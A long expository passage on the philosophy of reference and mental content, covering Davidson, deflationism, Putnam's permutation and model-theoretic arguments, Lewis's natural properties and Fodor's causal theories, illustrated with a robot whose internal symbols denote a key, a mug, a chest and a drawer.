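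McDowell owed much to Donald Davidson, who put the problem as a dilemma in *Reality Without Reference* (1977). We seem to need an account of reference before we can give an account of truth. But the evidence for a theory of someone's language lies in behaviour, and people use sentences, rather than isolated words, to achieve their purposes. Davidson's solution was to treat reference as a theoretical construct that exists only to serve a theory of truth. We can then use any relation between words and objects that yields the right truth conditions for sentences, and there is nothing more to explain about reference.

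Even if reference matters little, there are reasons to keep it in a theory. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, works through a small language whose ten names and ten predicates form a hundred simple sentences, such as "Asa runs". A theory that gave each of these sentences its own axiom would need 102 axioms, including one for "not" and one for "and". With an axiom for each name and each predicate instead, 22 are enough. A person who knew the language in this second way and forgot who Asa was would lose ten simple sentences at once, which is roughly what happens to us. And when the language includes "something" or "all", truth alone is no longer enough. The theory also has to specify whether a predicate applies to things that have no name, like the spoon in the robot's chest.

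Davidson kept reference in the theory but denied that it needed an explanation of its own. He called Field's strategy the building-block approach, because it explains truth in terms of reference and reference in terms of something non-semantic. According to Williams, Davidson accepted that the approach would work if someone could carry out the second step, but doubted that anyone could. Williams has some sympathy with this doubt. Explaining how names of ordinary objects refer is hard enough, and the approach also has to cover names for numbers and unobservable things, as well as words such as "most" and "quickly".

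This pessimism may be justified, but it does not show that Field was asking for the wrong thing, and a successful theory of primitive denotation would refute it. Davidson also still had to explain which non-semantic facts make one assignment of truth conditions to sentences correct, and his answer was a theory of interpretation. So part of the demand for a psychosemantics remains, as a question about whole sentences or whole minds. A drawback of Davidson's approach is that there may be no fact about what a single symbol denotes. If there is none, the question of whether the robot's n1 really stood for the key, and not for something else that worked equally well in the theory, has no answer.

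### The deflationist reply

Deflationists go further and hold that truth and reference have no nature for a theory to uncover. *Against Disquotation* distinguishes two forms of the view. The first holds that "It is true that snow is white" is equivalent to "Snow is white" or, in a strong version, that the two sentences express the same proposition. The second, disquotationalism, is about the truth of sentences, and holds that calling the sentence "Snow is white" true amounts to asserting that snow is white. Deflationists usually treat reference in a similar way, and say that "'Cicero' refers to Cicero" is about all there is to know about what "Cicero" refers to. A deflationist can accept that Tarski's lists don't explain truth or reference, because on this view neither has a nature to explain.

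In 1972 Field considered an objection he thought Quine would make. The objector grants that sentences like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" make the word "true" perfectly clear, and suspects that anyone who asks for more wants to step outside all our theories and attach them to reality. Field replied that he wanted an account of how people's use of words fits into what science already tells us about people, not a view from outside our theories. He wrote that "without such accounts our conceptual scheme breaks down from the inside". He also thought that clarity was not enough. The words "gene" and "valence" were clear long before anyone had reduced them, but the reductions were what showed them to be compatible with physicalism.

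Field admitted that this argument depends on how useful the notion of truth is. In his example, a friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow. You would not have expected snow there, but your friend knows snow when he sees it and has no reason to lie, so you conclude that what he said is probably true and hence that there was snow in Alabama. Deflationists reply that the last step requires only the simple equivalences. He later found this reasoning persuasive enough to become a prominent defender of deflationism.

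Deflationism is easiest to apply to sentences one already understands. The statement that "In(n1, n3)" is true if and only if In(n1, n3) is correct, but it is useless to an investigator who does not know the robot's notation. She needs a translation, such as one that pairs n1 with "the key". A deflationist then has to explain what makes one translation better than another. The explanation might include what causes the robot to store a sentence, or what the robot does as a result. Others try to build a psychosemantics from these same causes and effects, and the investigator needs to know them whether or not they constitute a deep relation called reference.

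The remaining disagreement is over what content is for. Fodor held that psychology explains what people do by citing the contents of their mental states. If he was right, those contents cannot be merely a convenient way to translate the states. A deflationist might say that the causal relations among internal sentences fully explain what people do, and that we assign truth conditions to those sentences only to use other people's beliefs as a guide to the world.

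### Lepore's charge against truth in a structure

Field criticizes a theory that uses the intended interpretation without explaining it. In 1983, Ernest Lepore attacked theories that define truth relative to any structure, without even specifying an intended interpretation. Glanzberg (2013), in *Explanation and Partiality in Semantic Theory*, discusses Lepore's argument using the sentence "Ernie is happy". Relative to a structure, the sentence is true if and only if the object that the structure assigns to "Ernie" belongs to the set that it assigns to "happy". You could know this for every structure without knowing what the sentence means. You would know only its grammatical form, which is roughly what readers know of the line about the mome raths in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Lepore concluded that such a theory does not state what a speaker understands.

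Glanzberg (2014) reports in *What Model Theory Does, and Does Not Do* that Lepore thought requiring the theorist to add which structure is the intended one would demand too much of speakers. Specifying the structure takes an enormous amount of factual information. For example, to give the set for "happy", one would have to know who is happy, and people understand the word without knowing that. The robot's sentences showed the same thing, since a single set of pairs gave them truth values but not truth conditions.

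Glanzberg accepts the argument but thinks it doesn't apply to most current work. Its supposed targets, linguists in the tradition of the logician Richard Montague, seldom mention structures once their analyses get interesting. A widely used textbook by Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer assigns Ernie himself to "Ernie", and assigns to "happy" the function that yields "true" for anyone who is happy. These assignments do not vary from structure to structure, and they provide the same information as Davidson's kind of theory, in which "is happy" applies to something if and only if it is happy.

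However, Field's complaint applies here again. Anyone who knows that "smokes" is a verb can write that it applies to the things that smoke, without knowing what smoking is. Such clauses state facts that a speaker has to know, but Glanzberg finds them "boring" because they explain only what is already obvious to someone who understands the word. As far as he knows, every semantic theory that gives truth conditions outright has to rely on clauses like these at some point.

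He does not conclude that semantics explains nothing. For some words it gives a full analysis. "Most As are Bs" is true if and only if there are more As that are Bs than As that are not:

|A ∩ B| > |A \ B|

It follows that "most dogs bark" is equivalent to "most dogs are dogs that bark". The same holds for "every" and "some", and linguists have proposed that it holds universally for words of this kind. The theory makes predictions that a list of meanings would not provide.

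A truth definition can explain part of an adjective's meaning. On one common analysis, an adjective places things on a scale. The scale for "wet" has a lowest point, no water at all, and anything at that point is dry. So a door that is not wet must be dry, whereas a door that is not large need not be small. The scale for "full" has two ends, so a glass can be half full. Nobody can be half tall, because the scale for "tall" does not have two ends. But different properties can have scales of the same shape, so the shape alone does not determine what "flexible" means. The theorist has to add that the scale measures flexibility, which does not explain the rest of the word's meaning.

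Glanzberg suggests that these failures reflect how word meanings are organised. He proposes that our knowledge of language includes the structural part of a word's meaning, such as the kind of scale, and a pointer to a concept outside the language faculty. He grants that this does not strictly follow from the lack of explanation, but considers it a reasonable inference. If he is right, linguists can leave the question of what "flexible" stands for to whoever studies concepts. Fodor could not leave the question to others, because in his theory the concept of flexibility is itself a word of Mentalese, and its content cannot come from a pointer to a further concept.

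## How many interpretations fit the same representations

There is always more than one interpretation that makes most of an agent's internal sentences true. An investigator who knows the sentences, but not what their words stand for, therefore can't find the right interpretation just by looking for one that makes most of them true. Some of the alternatives change what the words stand for but leave every sentence's truth condition as it was, and others change the truth conditions too.

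### Swapping the key and the mug

Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, point out that "Kim is taller than Sally" has the same truth condition as "Sally is shorter than Kim". A translator who thought that "Kim" names Sally, that "Sally" names Kim, and that "taller" means shorter would take the first sentence to mean what the second one means. Her three mistakes would cancel out, so she would still be right about when the sentence is true.

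The same method works for the robot whose four stored sentences place a key in a chest and a mug in a drawer. We now interpret n1 as denoting the mug and n2 the key, while n3 and n4 still denote the chest and the drawer. To compensate, we interpret "In" as a different relation, in*. To determine whether x is in* y, we first make a substitution: if x or y is the key or the mug, we replace it with the other. Then we check whether the resulting first thing is inside the second. So the mug is in* the chest if and only if the key is in the chest. For pairs that include neither the key nor the mug, in* is the same as in.

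Under this interpretation, In(n1, n3) is true if and only if the mug is in* the chest, which is the case if and only if the key is in the chest. This is the truth condition the designer intended, and the other three sentences also keep theirs. If someone moves the key to the drawer, the same two sentences become false under both interpretations. Nobody could tell the interpretations apart by moving things and checking which sentences were true.

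### Why the swap always works

Let π be a permutation of the domain D, which is a function that sends each object in D to an object in D, never sends two objects to the same one, and leaves no object out. Given an interpretation I, define a second interpretation J:

- For each name n, J(n) = π(I(n)).
- For each predicate P, J(P) is the set of all ⟨π(a1), …, π(ak)⟩ such that ⟨a1, …, ak⟩ is in I(P).

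For a sequence s = (s1, s2, …), write π(s) for (π(s1), π(s2), …). The claim is that s satisfies a formula under I if and only if π(s) satisfies it under J. The proof goes through Tarski's four clauses:

1. Simple formulas. If a term denotes a relative to s under I, it denotes π(a) relative to π(s) under J. For names this follows from the definition of J, and for variables from the definition of π(s). Since π never sends two objects to the same one, ⟨a1, …, ak⟩ is in I(P) exactly when ⟨π(a1), …, π(ak)⟩ is in J(P).
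2. Negation. If the claim holds for A, then s fails to satisfy A under I exactly when π(s) fails to satisfy A under J.
3. Conjunction. If the claim holds for A and for B, it holds for A ∧ B.
4. "All". Because π leaves no object out, the sequences that differ from π(s) in the kth place at most are just the images of those that differ from s in the kth place at most. So if the claim holds for A, it holds for ∀xk A.

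Every formula is built from simple ones by these steps, so the claim holds for every formula, and I and J make the same sentences true. This remains so if we add an identity sign, because π(a) and π(b) are the same object only if a and b are.

The argument so far covers truth values in a single situation, but it extends to truth conditions if we apply π to the predicates in every possible world. I assume for simplicity that the same objects exist in each. The same sentences are then true under I and J in each world. Four objects have 4! = 24 permutations, one of which changes nothing, so 23 other interpretations assign the same truth condition as the intended one to every sentence the robot could form, including those it has not stored.

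In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) proved a version of the result for a language of predicates. If at least one predicate applies, in some world, to some things and not others, there is a second interpretation that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in every world. This condition needs a small repair for two-place predicates, because "is identical with" holds of some pairs and not others, but no permutation changes which pairs it holds of. Putnam's version also allows a different permutation in each world.

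Putnam's best-known example uses the invented words "cat*" and "mat*". In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat*" applies to cherries and "mat*" to trees. In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat*" applies to cats and "mat*" to mats. In the remaining worlds no cat is on a mat, and Putnam defined the words so that no cat* is on a mat* either. "A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat, although in the actual world "cat*" applies to cherries.

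The linguist George Lakoff took such examples to refute model-theoretic semantics, arguing that changing the meanings of the parts must change the meaning of the whole. Abbott and Hauser's sentences about Kim and Sally are counterexamples to that principle. Abbott and Hauser also observe that truth conditions leave reference open in any semantic framework.

### Keeping the ordinary meaning of "in"

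The relation in* is so contrived that an investigator might refuse to consider it and insist that "In" means in. The key is in the chest and the mug is in the drawer, so exactly one other way of assigning the four objects to the four names then makes all the stored sentences true: n1 denotes the mug, n2 the key, n3 the drawer and n4 the chest.

This alternative does change the truth conditions, as we can see by moving the key to the drawer:

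| Stored sentence | Truth condition as designed | After the move | Truth condition with names reassigned | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In(n1, n3) | The key is in the chest | False | The mug is in the drawer | True |
| In(n2, n4) | The mug is in the drawer | True | The key is in the chest | False |
| ¬In(n1, n4) | The key is not in the drawer | False | The mug is not in the chest | True |
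| ¬In(n2, n3) | The mug is not in the chest | True | The key is not in the drawer | False |

The reassignment worked before the key was moved only because of a symmetry, which the move destroyed. Before the move, swapping the key with the mug and the chest with the drawer left {⟨key, chest⟩, ⟨mug, drawer⟩} unchanged, so "In" needed no adjustment.

Some philosophers identify the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On that view, the interpretation that uses in* ascribes to the robot the same beliefs that its designer would, if the robot has any. Whether n1 denotes the key or the mug then affects only how a sentence's content is built from its parts. But the interpretation that keeps the ordinary "in" assigns In(n1, n3) a different set of worlds, so it ascribes a different belief.

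Taken together, the four sentences have the same content on both interpretations, since the table lists the same four conditions twice in a different order. The interpretations disagree when the robot changes its mind. Suppose it looks into the drawer after the move, deletes In(n1, n3) and ¬In(n1, n4), and stores In(n1, n4). On the designer's interpretation, the three remaining sentences mean that the key is in the drawer, that the mug is in the drawer, and that the mug is not in the chest. All of them are true. With the names reassigned, they mean that the mug is in the chest, that the key is in the chest, and that the key is not in the drawer. All of these are false, even though the robot has just looked into the drawer.

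That seems a good reason to reject the reassignment, but it relies on the assumption that looking into a drawer tends to produce true sentences about what is there. That assumption is part of a theory of how the sentences get their content and doesn't follow from the sentences alone.

Sets of worlds may also be too coarse to be the contents of beliefs. For example, every truth of arithmetic is true in every possible world, but someone can believe one and doubt another. If a belief's content also depends on which objects and relations it is about, even the swap with in* changes what the robot believes. Fodor could not say that the swap leaves the belief unchanged, because on his theory the words of Mentalese have contents of their own.

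### How little structure fixes

If the investigator may choose both what the names denote and what "In" means, she learns almost nothing from the four sentences. She could let n1 and n3 both denote the key, let n2 and n4 both denote the mug, and let "In" mean "is the same thing as". The sentences in the robot's store would then mean only that the key is the key, the mug is the mug, and neither is the other, which is true no matter where the objects are.

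Adding axioms rules out this interpretation but does not help much. The axiom that no two things are in each other, which also implies that nothing is in itself, conflicts with reading "In" as identity. With that axiom, the robot's sentences can be true only if there are at least three things. If we also add the axiom that whatever is in a thing is in anything that contains that thing, there must be at least four. But any four things are enough, since we can call them a, b, c and d and let "In" stand for the set {⟨a, c⟩, ⟨b, d⟩}.

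The mathematician Max Newman made this kind of objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that there is always some relation with the required structure, provided that there are enough things, because any set of pairs counts as a relation. Knowledge of structure alone would therefore be knowledge of little more than how many things there are. (The same freedom is a problem for anyone who chooses an alignment map, which pairs a neural network's internal states with the variables of an algorithm.)

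### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) used results like these to make a general argument about reference. He began with the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, which states that if a set of first-order sentences in a countable vocabulary is true in some structure, it is true in a countable one, whose objects can be numbered with whole numbers. It is a theorem of set theory that the real numbers cannot be numbered this way, yet if set theory is true in any structure, it is true in a countable one.

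In 1922 the logician Thoralf Skolem explained why this is not a contradiction. Within a structure, "the real numbers cannot be numbered" means only that no relation in that structure pairs them with the whole numbers, though a relation outside it may. But if the axioms are true in such a structure, they do not determine what mathematicians mean by "set".

A stronger form of the theorem shows that observation does not help. We can form the countable structure by removing objects from the original one without changing how the predicates apply to the objects that remain. Putnam argued that even if we could measure countably many physical quantities at every space-time point with rational coordinates, some countable structure would preserve every result.

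He then extended the argument to science as a whole. Suppose scientists had an ideal theory, which was consistent, agreed with every observation and had every other virtue they look for. The realists Putnam was attacking hold that it might still be false. But Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a consistent theory is true in some structure. We can replace the objects in that structure that correspond to observable things with the observable things themselves, and adjust the predicates to match. The theory is then true under an interpretation that agrees with every observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* adds a step for an infinite world. If the theory implies that there are infinitely many things, another form of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem provides a structure of the same size as the world.

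Putnam asked what else could make an interpretation the intended one. If nothing else can, the ideal theory is true on every intended interpretation, so it cannot be false.

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that the argument hardly needs these theorems. A consistent theory is true in some structure, and any world with enough things in it contains a copy of that structure, so the theory is true of that world under some interpretation. Lewis credited Newman with anticipating this. He also noticed that the theory need not be ideal, because the proof uses only its consistency.

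After someone moves the key, two of the robot's sentences are false. But we could interpret "In" as the set {⟨key, chest⟩, ⟨mug, drawer⟩} regardless of where the key is, and then all four are true. If no interpretation were better than this one, the robot could not be wrong about where anything was. A consistent agent could be wrong only about the number of things in the world. Lewis thought this conclusion incredible and treated the argument as a paradox. We know that something in the argument is wrong, and the task is to find out what.

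Putnam did not accept that reference is indeterminate. As Abbott and Hauser explain, he meant his argument to reduce a strong form of realism to absurdity. In 1980 he held that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences, which leaves no gap between words and objects. On this view, an interpretation on which "cat" applies to dogs is unintended simply because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. This answer may satisfy a speaker thinking about her own words, but it is less useful to an investigator studying another agent's internal symbols, because the agent's intentions are part of what the investigator is trying to discover.

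Putnam applied the argument to Mentalese as well. He argued that if the brain's understanding of Mentalese is only a program for using it, that program concerns only what happens inside the brain. It would not determine what any Mentalese predicate applies to outside the brain, so no concept would have a determinate extension.

### A war or a game of chess

Fodor agreed with much of this. In 1980 he defended the view, which he called the formality condition, that mental processes operate on representations only through their formal, non-semantic properties. A process that deletes a sentence because its negation has just arrived responds to the shapes of the two sentences, not to the key or the drawer. Permuting what the symbols stand for does not change any of these processes, so nothing about them can be a reason to prefer one permutation to another.

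Two years earlier Fodor had illustrated this in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother", a paper against the view that a symbol's meaning consists in the procedures a computer carries out with it. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recounts the example, which Fodor got from Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, yet both go through identical internal steps. A change in some register might stand for the movement of tanks in one machine and the movement of a rook in the other, and the steps themselves do not determine which it stands for.

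This example goes further than swapping the key and the mug under in*, since the two interpretations of the program differ even in subject matter. It is only a thought experiment, but Rapaport mentions a real method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, with a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. A realistic simulation of a war is unlikely to match a game of chess at every step, and a match becomes less likely as the program gets longer, but the permutation proof applies to programs of any length.

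Another of his examples, from Michael Rescorla, shows that the choice of interpretation can decide whether a machine has made a mistake. A computer receives the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5. In base 10, it has correctly found their greatest common divisor. In base 13, they stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the answer is wrong.

The formality condition seems to conflict with Fodor's belief that psychological laws concern the contents of mental states. Stephen Stich asked how both could be true. Fodor replied that the laws and the mechanisms belong to different levels. It is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, but the genetic mechanism behind it does not involve tallness. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, disagreed because he thought that the laws of mental processes are the laws of psychology, and that syntactic properties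 do not implement them.

Devitt also complained that Fodor failed to distinguish "formal" from "syntactic" properties. A formal property, strictly speaking, is something like a shape or a pattern of switches. A syntactic property, such as being a noun, depends on a symbol's relations to other symbols in the same system. The distinction matters for the general debate but not for the robot, because neither the shape of n1 nor its grammatical role connects it to the key in particular.

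### Is a causal constraint just more theory?

An obvious response is that causes connect the robot's symbols to the world. Perhaps light reflected from the key into the robot's camera caused the robot to create the symbol n1. If a name denotes whatever caused it in this way, n1 denotes the key, and every interpretation that assigns the mug to n1 is wrong.

Putnam considered this response and called it "just adding more theory". If we add a causal theory of reference to the sentences we already accept, "causes" becomes one more predicate that we can reinterpret along with the rest. For the robot, we could add a sentence stating that n1 stands in the relation "Causes" to a certain symbol. If we then swap the key and the mug and interpret "Causes" as a different relation, causing*, the new sentence remains true while n1 denotes the mug. According to Putnam, "causes" could fix the reference of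 other words only if some "metaphysical glue" already attached it to one definite relation.

Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint. The causal theorist requires that n1 denote the thing that actually caused it, which is different from requiring that the interpretation make the sentences of the causal theory true. An interpretation that assigns the mug to n1 breaks this requirement, whatever meaning it gives the word "causes". Michael Devitt had given the same answer in defence of his own causal theory.

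Lewis did not expect this reply to silence Putnam. A sceptic can always ask what gives the words of the reply their reference. If the causal theorist repeats her answer, she assumes what the sceptic disputes, and if she gives a different one, the sceptic can ask the same question about that. Lewis, following Devitt, concluded that she can fail to win this argument and still have correctly described, in words that do refer, what makes them refer.

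Lewis took the lesson of Putnam's paradox to be that what we say and think does not settle how our words get their reference, and that Putnam was wrong to write "We interpret our languages or nothing does." He thought there was a better motive for Putnam's position, the tempting idea that we make a theory of reference true by deciding to use words in accordance with it. Any constraint on reference would then be something we say or think, and so would be more theory.

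A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever did certain things because the other words in his description already refer. If we try to introduce every word in the language this way at once, the only constraint left is that the whole theory be true, and Putnam argued that some interpretation meets this constraint in almost any world. Lewis called the view that all reference is fixed this way global descriptivism, and he held that Putnam's argument refutes it, so something else must constrain reference.

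Putnam had also suggested that direct mental grasp of objects would solve the problem if it existed, though he thought the idea scientifically disreputable. Lewis found this puzzling, because if holding a cat is just more theory, it is hard to see why grasping her with "noetic rays" would be any better.

I think Lewis and Devitt are right about this, and their reply is especially strong when the subject is somebody else's mind. An investigator who asks what n1 denotes is using her own language, in which "cause" already means cause. A doubt about whether her word has a definite reference would extend to everything she says, including her description of the robot's camera, so it gives her no special reason to worry about n1. Still, the reply shows only that a causal constraint could fix reference, not which of a symbol's many causes determines what it denotes.

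### Natural properties

Lewis preferred a constraint that depends on what the world is like, not on how it is causally linked to speakers. He took it from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist. Of the countless classes of things, most are miscellaneous, but a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis held that these natural classes are better candidates for what our words refer to.

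The idea fits Lewis's account of properties. He argued in 1983 that a property is just a class of actual and possible things, so being a donkey is the class of all donkeys in all worlds. On this account there are as many properties as classes, and in* is as real a relation as in, so the two can differ only in how natural they are.

Naturalness comes in degrees. In Lewis's examples, the class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, and the class of green things is less natural than either. All three are far more natural than most classes. The most natural properties are fundamental physical ones such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions connecting another property to these, the less natural it is. Starting from physics matters because two properties can each be defined in terms of the other. We defined in* as in with two objects exchanged, but someone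 who began with in* could define in by exchanging them back.

Lewis holds that the correct interpretation best balances making our total theory true against assigning natural referents. This explains why "cat" can refer to cats even though physics describes more natural classes. If "cat" referred to particles with a certain charge, most of what we say about cats would be false. The balance also explains how a theory can be false. Letting "In" stand for an arbitrary set of pairs would make the robot's sentences true even after the key has moved, but that referent is less natural.

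*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* uses the notion of fit to describe how Lewis's later view differs from his earlier one. A semantic theory fits if it pairs each sentence with the right content. The permutation proof shows that when contents are sets of worlds, J fits as well as I, so fit cannot determine whether the referent is the key or the mug. A preference for natural referents can, because I uses in where J uses the less natural in*.

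Putnam called the appeal to elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and objected that it was contrary to physicalism. Lewis answered that physics claims to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who treats all classes as equal cannot take physics at face value. This is a good answer for mass and charge, but it is less clear that anyone can define the relation of being inside a chest in terms of such properties, let alone compare the definition's length with that of a rival. Lewis himself doubted that his constraint would deal with all of Quine's examples, such as the suggestion that a word we translate as "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts, and he was prepared to accept some indeterminacy.

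Lewis framed his reply to Putnam in terms of language. He would have preferred to start with beliefs and desires, but he thought that would only move the problem. Even so, Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, identifies this reply as Lewis's most detailed response to the question of how thoughts can be about things.

Naturalness counts against using in* to interpret the robot's sentences, but not against the interpretation that keeps the ordinary "in" and assigns n1 the mug, n2 the key, n3 the drawer and n4 the chest. Mugs are no less natural than keys, and before anyone moved the key both interpretations made every stored sentence true. A larger store might decide between them. If the robot also stored a sentence meaning that n1 opens the front door, and "opens" had its natural interpretation, n1 would have to be the key.

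Lewis preferred to bring causes in the same way, as descriptions in the agent's own theory. If the robot stored a sentence meaning that n1 was the cause of a certain symbol, and the word for causing referred to causation because causation is natural, that sentence could also decide between the interpretations. This robot stores nothing about causes or doors, but it doesn't need to if the causal link itself determines what n1 denotes.

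## Fodor's causal account of where content comes from

Many things helped to cause the robot's symbol n1, including the key, the light in the room, the robot's camera and the engineer who built the camera. A causal theory of content has to specify which of them the symbol stands for. Fodor worked on this problem through the 1980s and into the 1990s, mostly as it applies to the words of Mentalese.

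### Simple symbols and whole sentences

In *Psychosemantics* Fodor used causes to explain only what the simple, non-logical symbols of Mentalese stand for. For longer expressions he relied on a Tarski-style truth definition. His causal theory is therefore an attempt at the account of primitive denotation that Field had asked for.

Philosophers often write the words of Mentalese in capitals, so COW is the mental symbol that supposedly stands for cows. Suppose causal connections determine that COW applies to cows and PURPLE to purple things. Tarski's clauses then imply that "for some x, COW(x) ∧ PURPLE(x)" is true if and only if some cow is purple. The thought can have this truth condition even if no purple cow has ever caused it, because only its simple parts need the right causal connections.

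### The crude causal theory

Causes can determine what a representation is about when resemblance cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph that is of Judy, and not of her identical twin, because Judy was in front of the camera.

The simplest causal theory, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol to occur. On this theory, the symbol COW means cow because cows reliably cause it to occur.

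Now suppose that Mary drives past a field on a dark night. There is a horse in the field, the horse causes COW to occur in her, and she comes to believe that there is a cow in the field. Her belief ought to be false. But on the crude theory it is true:

1. Horses on dark nights reliably cause COW in Mary, and so do cows.
2. The occurrence of COW therefore correlates better with the presence of a cow or a horse on a dark night than with the presence of a cow.
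3. So COW means "cow or horse on a dark night".
4. There is a horse in the field and the night is dark, so Mary's belief is true.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the third step. The same reasoning would make any other mistake count as true, since we can always add whatever caused the mistake to the symbol's meaning.

Fodor traced the trouble to the idea of causation. A state of affairs must obtain to cause a symbol to occur, so if it is also the symbol's truth condition, the symbol is true. A causal theory therefore seems able to give a symbol a truth condition only when that condition is met. Smoke means fire and certain spots mean measles in a sense that doesn't allow for falsehood, because if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots did not mean measles.

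Some unwanted causes of COW do not involve a mistake. If a child asks Mary where milk comes from, the question may cause COW to occur in her, but she has not mistaken anything for a cow.

### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his theory, a symbol carries information about whatever it correlates with, provided the correlation is lawful and not a coincidence. He distinguished the period when someone is learning a symbol from the period afterwards. While Mary is learning COW, a teacher makes sure that she sees cows close up and in good light. The correlation she acquires in these lessons fixes what COW means. If a horse triggers COW years later, the resulting belief is false because the symbol already means cow.

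Fodor called this "ingenious but hopeless" in "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". He doubted there is any moment when learning a symbol ends and real use of it begins, and a vague boundary seems a poor basis for the distinction between truth and falsity. The proposal also covers only learned symbols, so innate information could never be false.

His main objection was that the proposal fails even if the learning period has a sharp end. Suppose Mary met only cows during her lessons. If she had met a horse on a dark night before the lessons ended, it would have caused COW in her then too, because we are assuming that horses on dark nights have that effect on her afterwards. So she acquired a disposition to produce COW in response both to cows and to horses on dark nights. Dretske could not dismiss the horse as hypothetical, because his own theory relies on what would have caused a symbol as well as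 on what did.

He could reply that the teacher would have corrected Mary if she had responded to a horse. But then COW means cow because the teacher intended to reward only responses to cows, and a naturalistic theory of content is supposed to explain states like intentions.

Another way to exclude the horse is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. This works well for instruments. When a voltmeter reads zero, it indicates that there is no voltage, not that there is either no voltage or corrosion on the terminals, and we know this because we know what the device is for. Fodor compared the voltmeter with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the temperature of the air and the temperature of his body. Nothing about the coin determines which temperature it represents and which is a background condition. And even if COW means cow when the light is good, it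 doesn't follow that it means cow in the dark.

Fodor's own solution in 1984 appealed to the natural purposes of the mechanisms that produce beliefs. He accepted the awkward consequence that beliefs must be true when these mechanisms work normally. He soon rejected the appeal to biological purposes and looked for a solution in the causes themselves.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's new idea was that mistakes depend on successes. A horse can cause COW in Mary because she takes it for a cow, whereas a cow does not need horses to have this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the core of the theory as three conditions. COW means cow if:

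1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If things other than cows actually cause COW, their doing so depends on cows' causing COW, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds between the causal connections as they are now. How the thinker acquired them is irrelevant.

The laws in question need not be exceptionless. They hold "other things being equal", like the laws of geology.

We can apply the conditions to the horse by supposing that each connection is broken in turn. If cows could not cause COW in Mary, a horse that merely looked like a cow could not either. But if Mary had better night vision, horses would stop causing COW and cows would still cause it. The horse connection therefore depends on the cow connection and not the reverse, so COW means cow, and Mary's belief about the field is false. The same reasoning applies to the child's question about milk, which would not bring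 COW to mind if cows could not.

What about the reading "cow or horse on a dark night"? With better night vision, being one or the other would no longer be enough to cause COW, though being a cow still would be. If cows lost their power to cause COW, neither animal would cause it. So the disjunctive connection depends on the cow connection. (This is the encyclopedia's explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that Fodor gave a different one in 1987 and another in 1990.)

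The third condition excludes purely historical dependence. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivation does not mean food. Similarly, someone might have learned to apply COW to cows entirely by looking at horses, but we would not want her symbol to mean horse for that reason.

Fodor's 1987 account required all cows to cause COW when they have affected the thinker's senses and the thinker is ideally placed to perceive them. "A Theory of Content" (1990) requires only a law that cows cause COW, but it adds two conditions about what actually happens. Cows must cause some occurrences of COW, and so must things other than cows. Fodor called the second condition robustness. It captures the fact that a symbol, unlike spots or smoke, can have many different causes and still mean the same thing each time.

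Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient for meaning, so a symbol that fails them might still get its meaning in some other way. This matters for several of the hard cases.

### Causes at the sense organs

Cows cause COW through light, retinas and nerves. Suppose, unrealistically, that every cow produces the same pattern on Mary's retina, and that this pattern causes COW. If the pattern stopped causing COW, cows would stop causing it too. But if cows came to look different, the pattern would still cause COW whenever it occurred. The connection between cows and COW therefore depends on the connection between the pattern and COW, but not vice versa, so on Fodor's account COW means the pattern.

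Cows look, sound and smell many different ways. If one view of a cow stopped causing COW, cows would still cause it through other patterns of stimulation, so COW does not mean any single pattern. But each pattern would still cause COW if cows changed their appearance, so the link between the pattern and COW does not depend on cows. Condition 2 then fails for cows as well, and the theory gives COW no meaning. In 1990, Fodor gave two reasons for denying that symbols mean patterns of stimulation. Adams and Aizawa challenged both in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997).

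Adams and Aizawa had earlier raised a similar problem about electrodes. A well-placed electrode could presumably trigger whatever brain event COW is, whether or not cows could. The word "actually" in condition 2 seems to avoid this problem for people who have never had an electrode in their brains, but it does not avoid it for a patient who has one. It would be odd if a surgeon could take away her symbol's meaning by turning on a current.

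### Cows and undetached cow parts

Wherever there is a cow, there are also undetached cow parts, such as a head still attached to the animal. If cows cause COW, so do undetached cow parts, and nobody can break one connection without breaking the other. Because each connection depends on the other, the theory gives no reason to interpret COW as "cow" rather than "undetached cow part", which is a causal version of Quine's puzzle about "rabbit".

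Fodor replied in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that patterns of inference can separate "rabbit" from "rabbit part". His strategy is to identify an agent's logical words from how the agent reasons with them, and then look at the inferences the agent draws with the disputed word. To adapt the idea to cows, suppose Mary readily infers "this COW has a tail" from "this COW has horns". This inference is reasonable if "COW" means cow but bad if it means undetached cow part, since a cow's head has horns but no tail.

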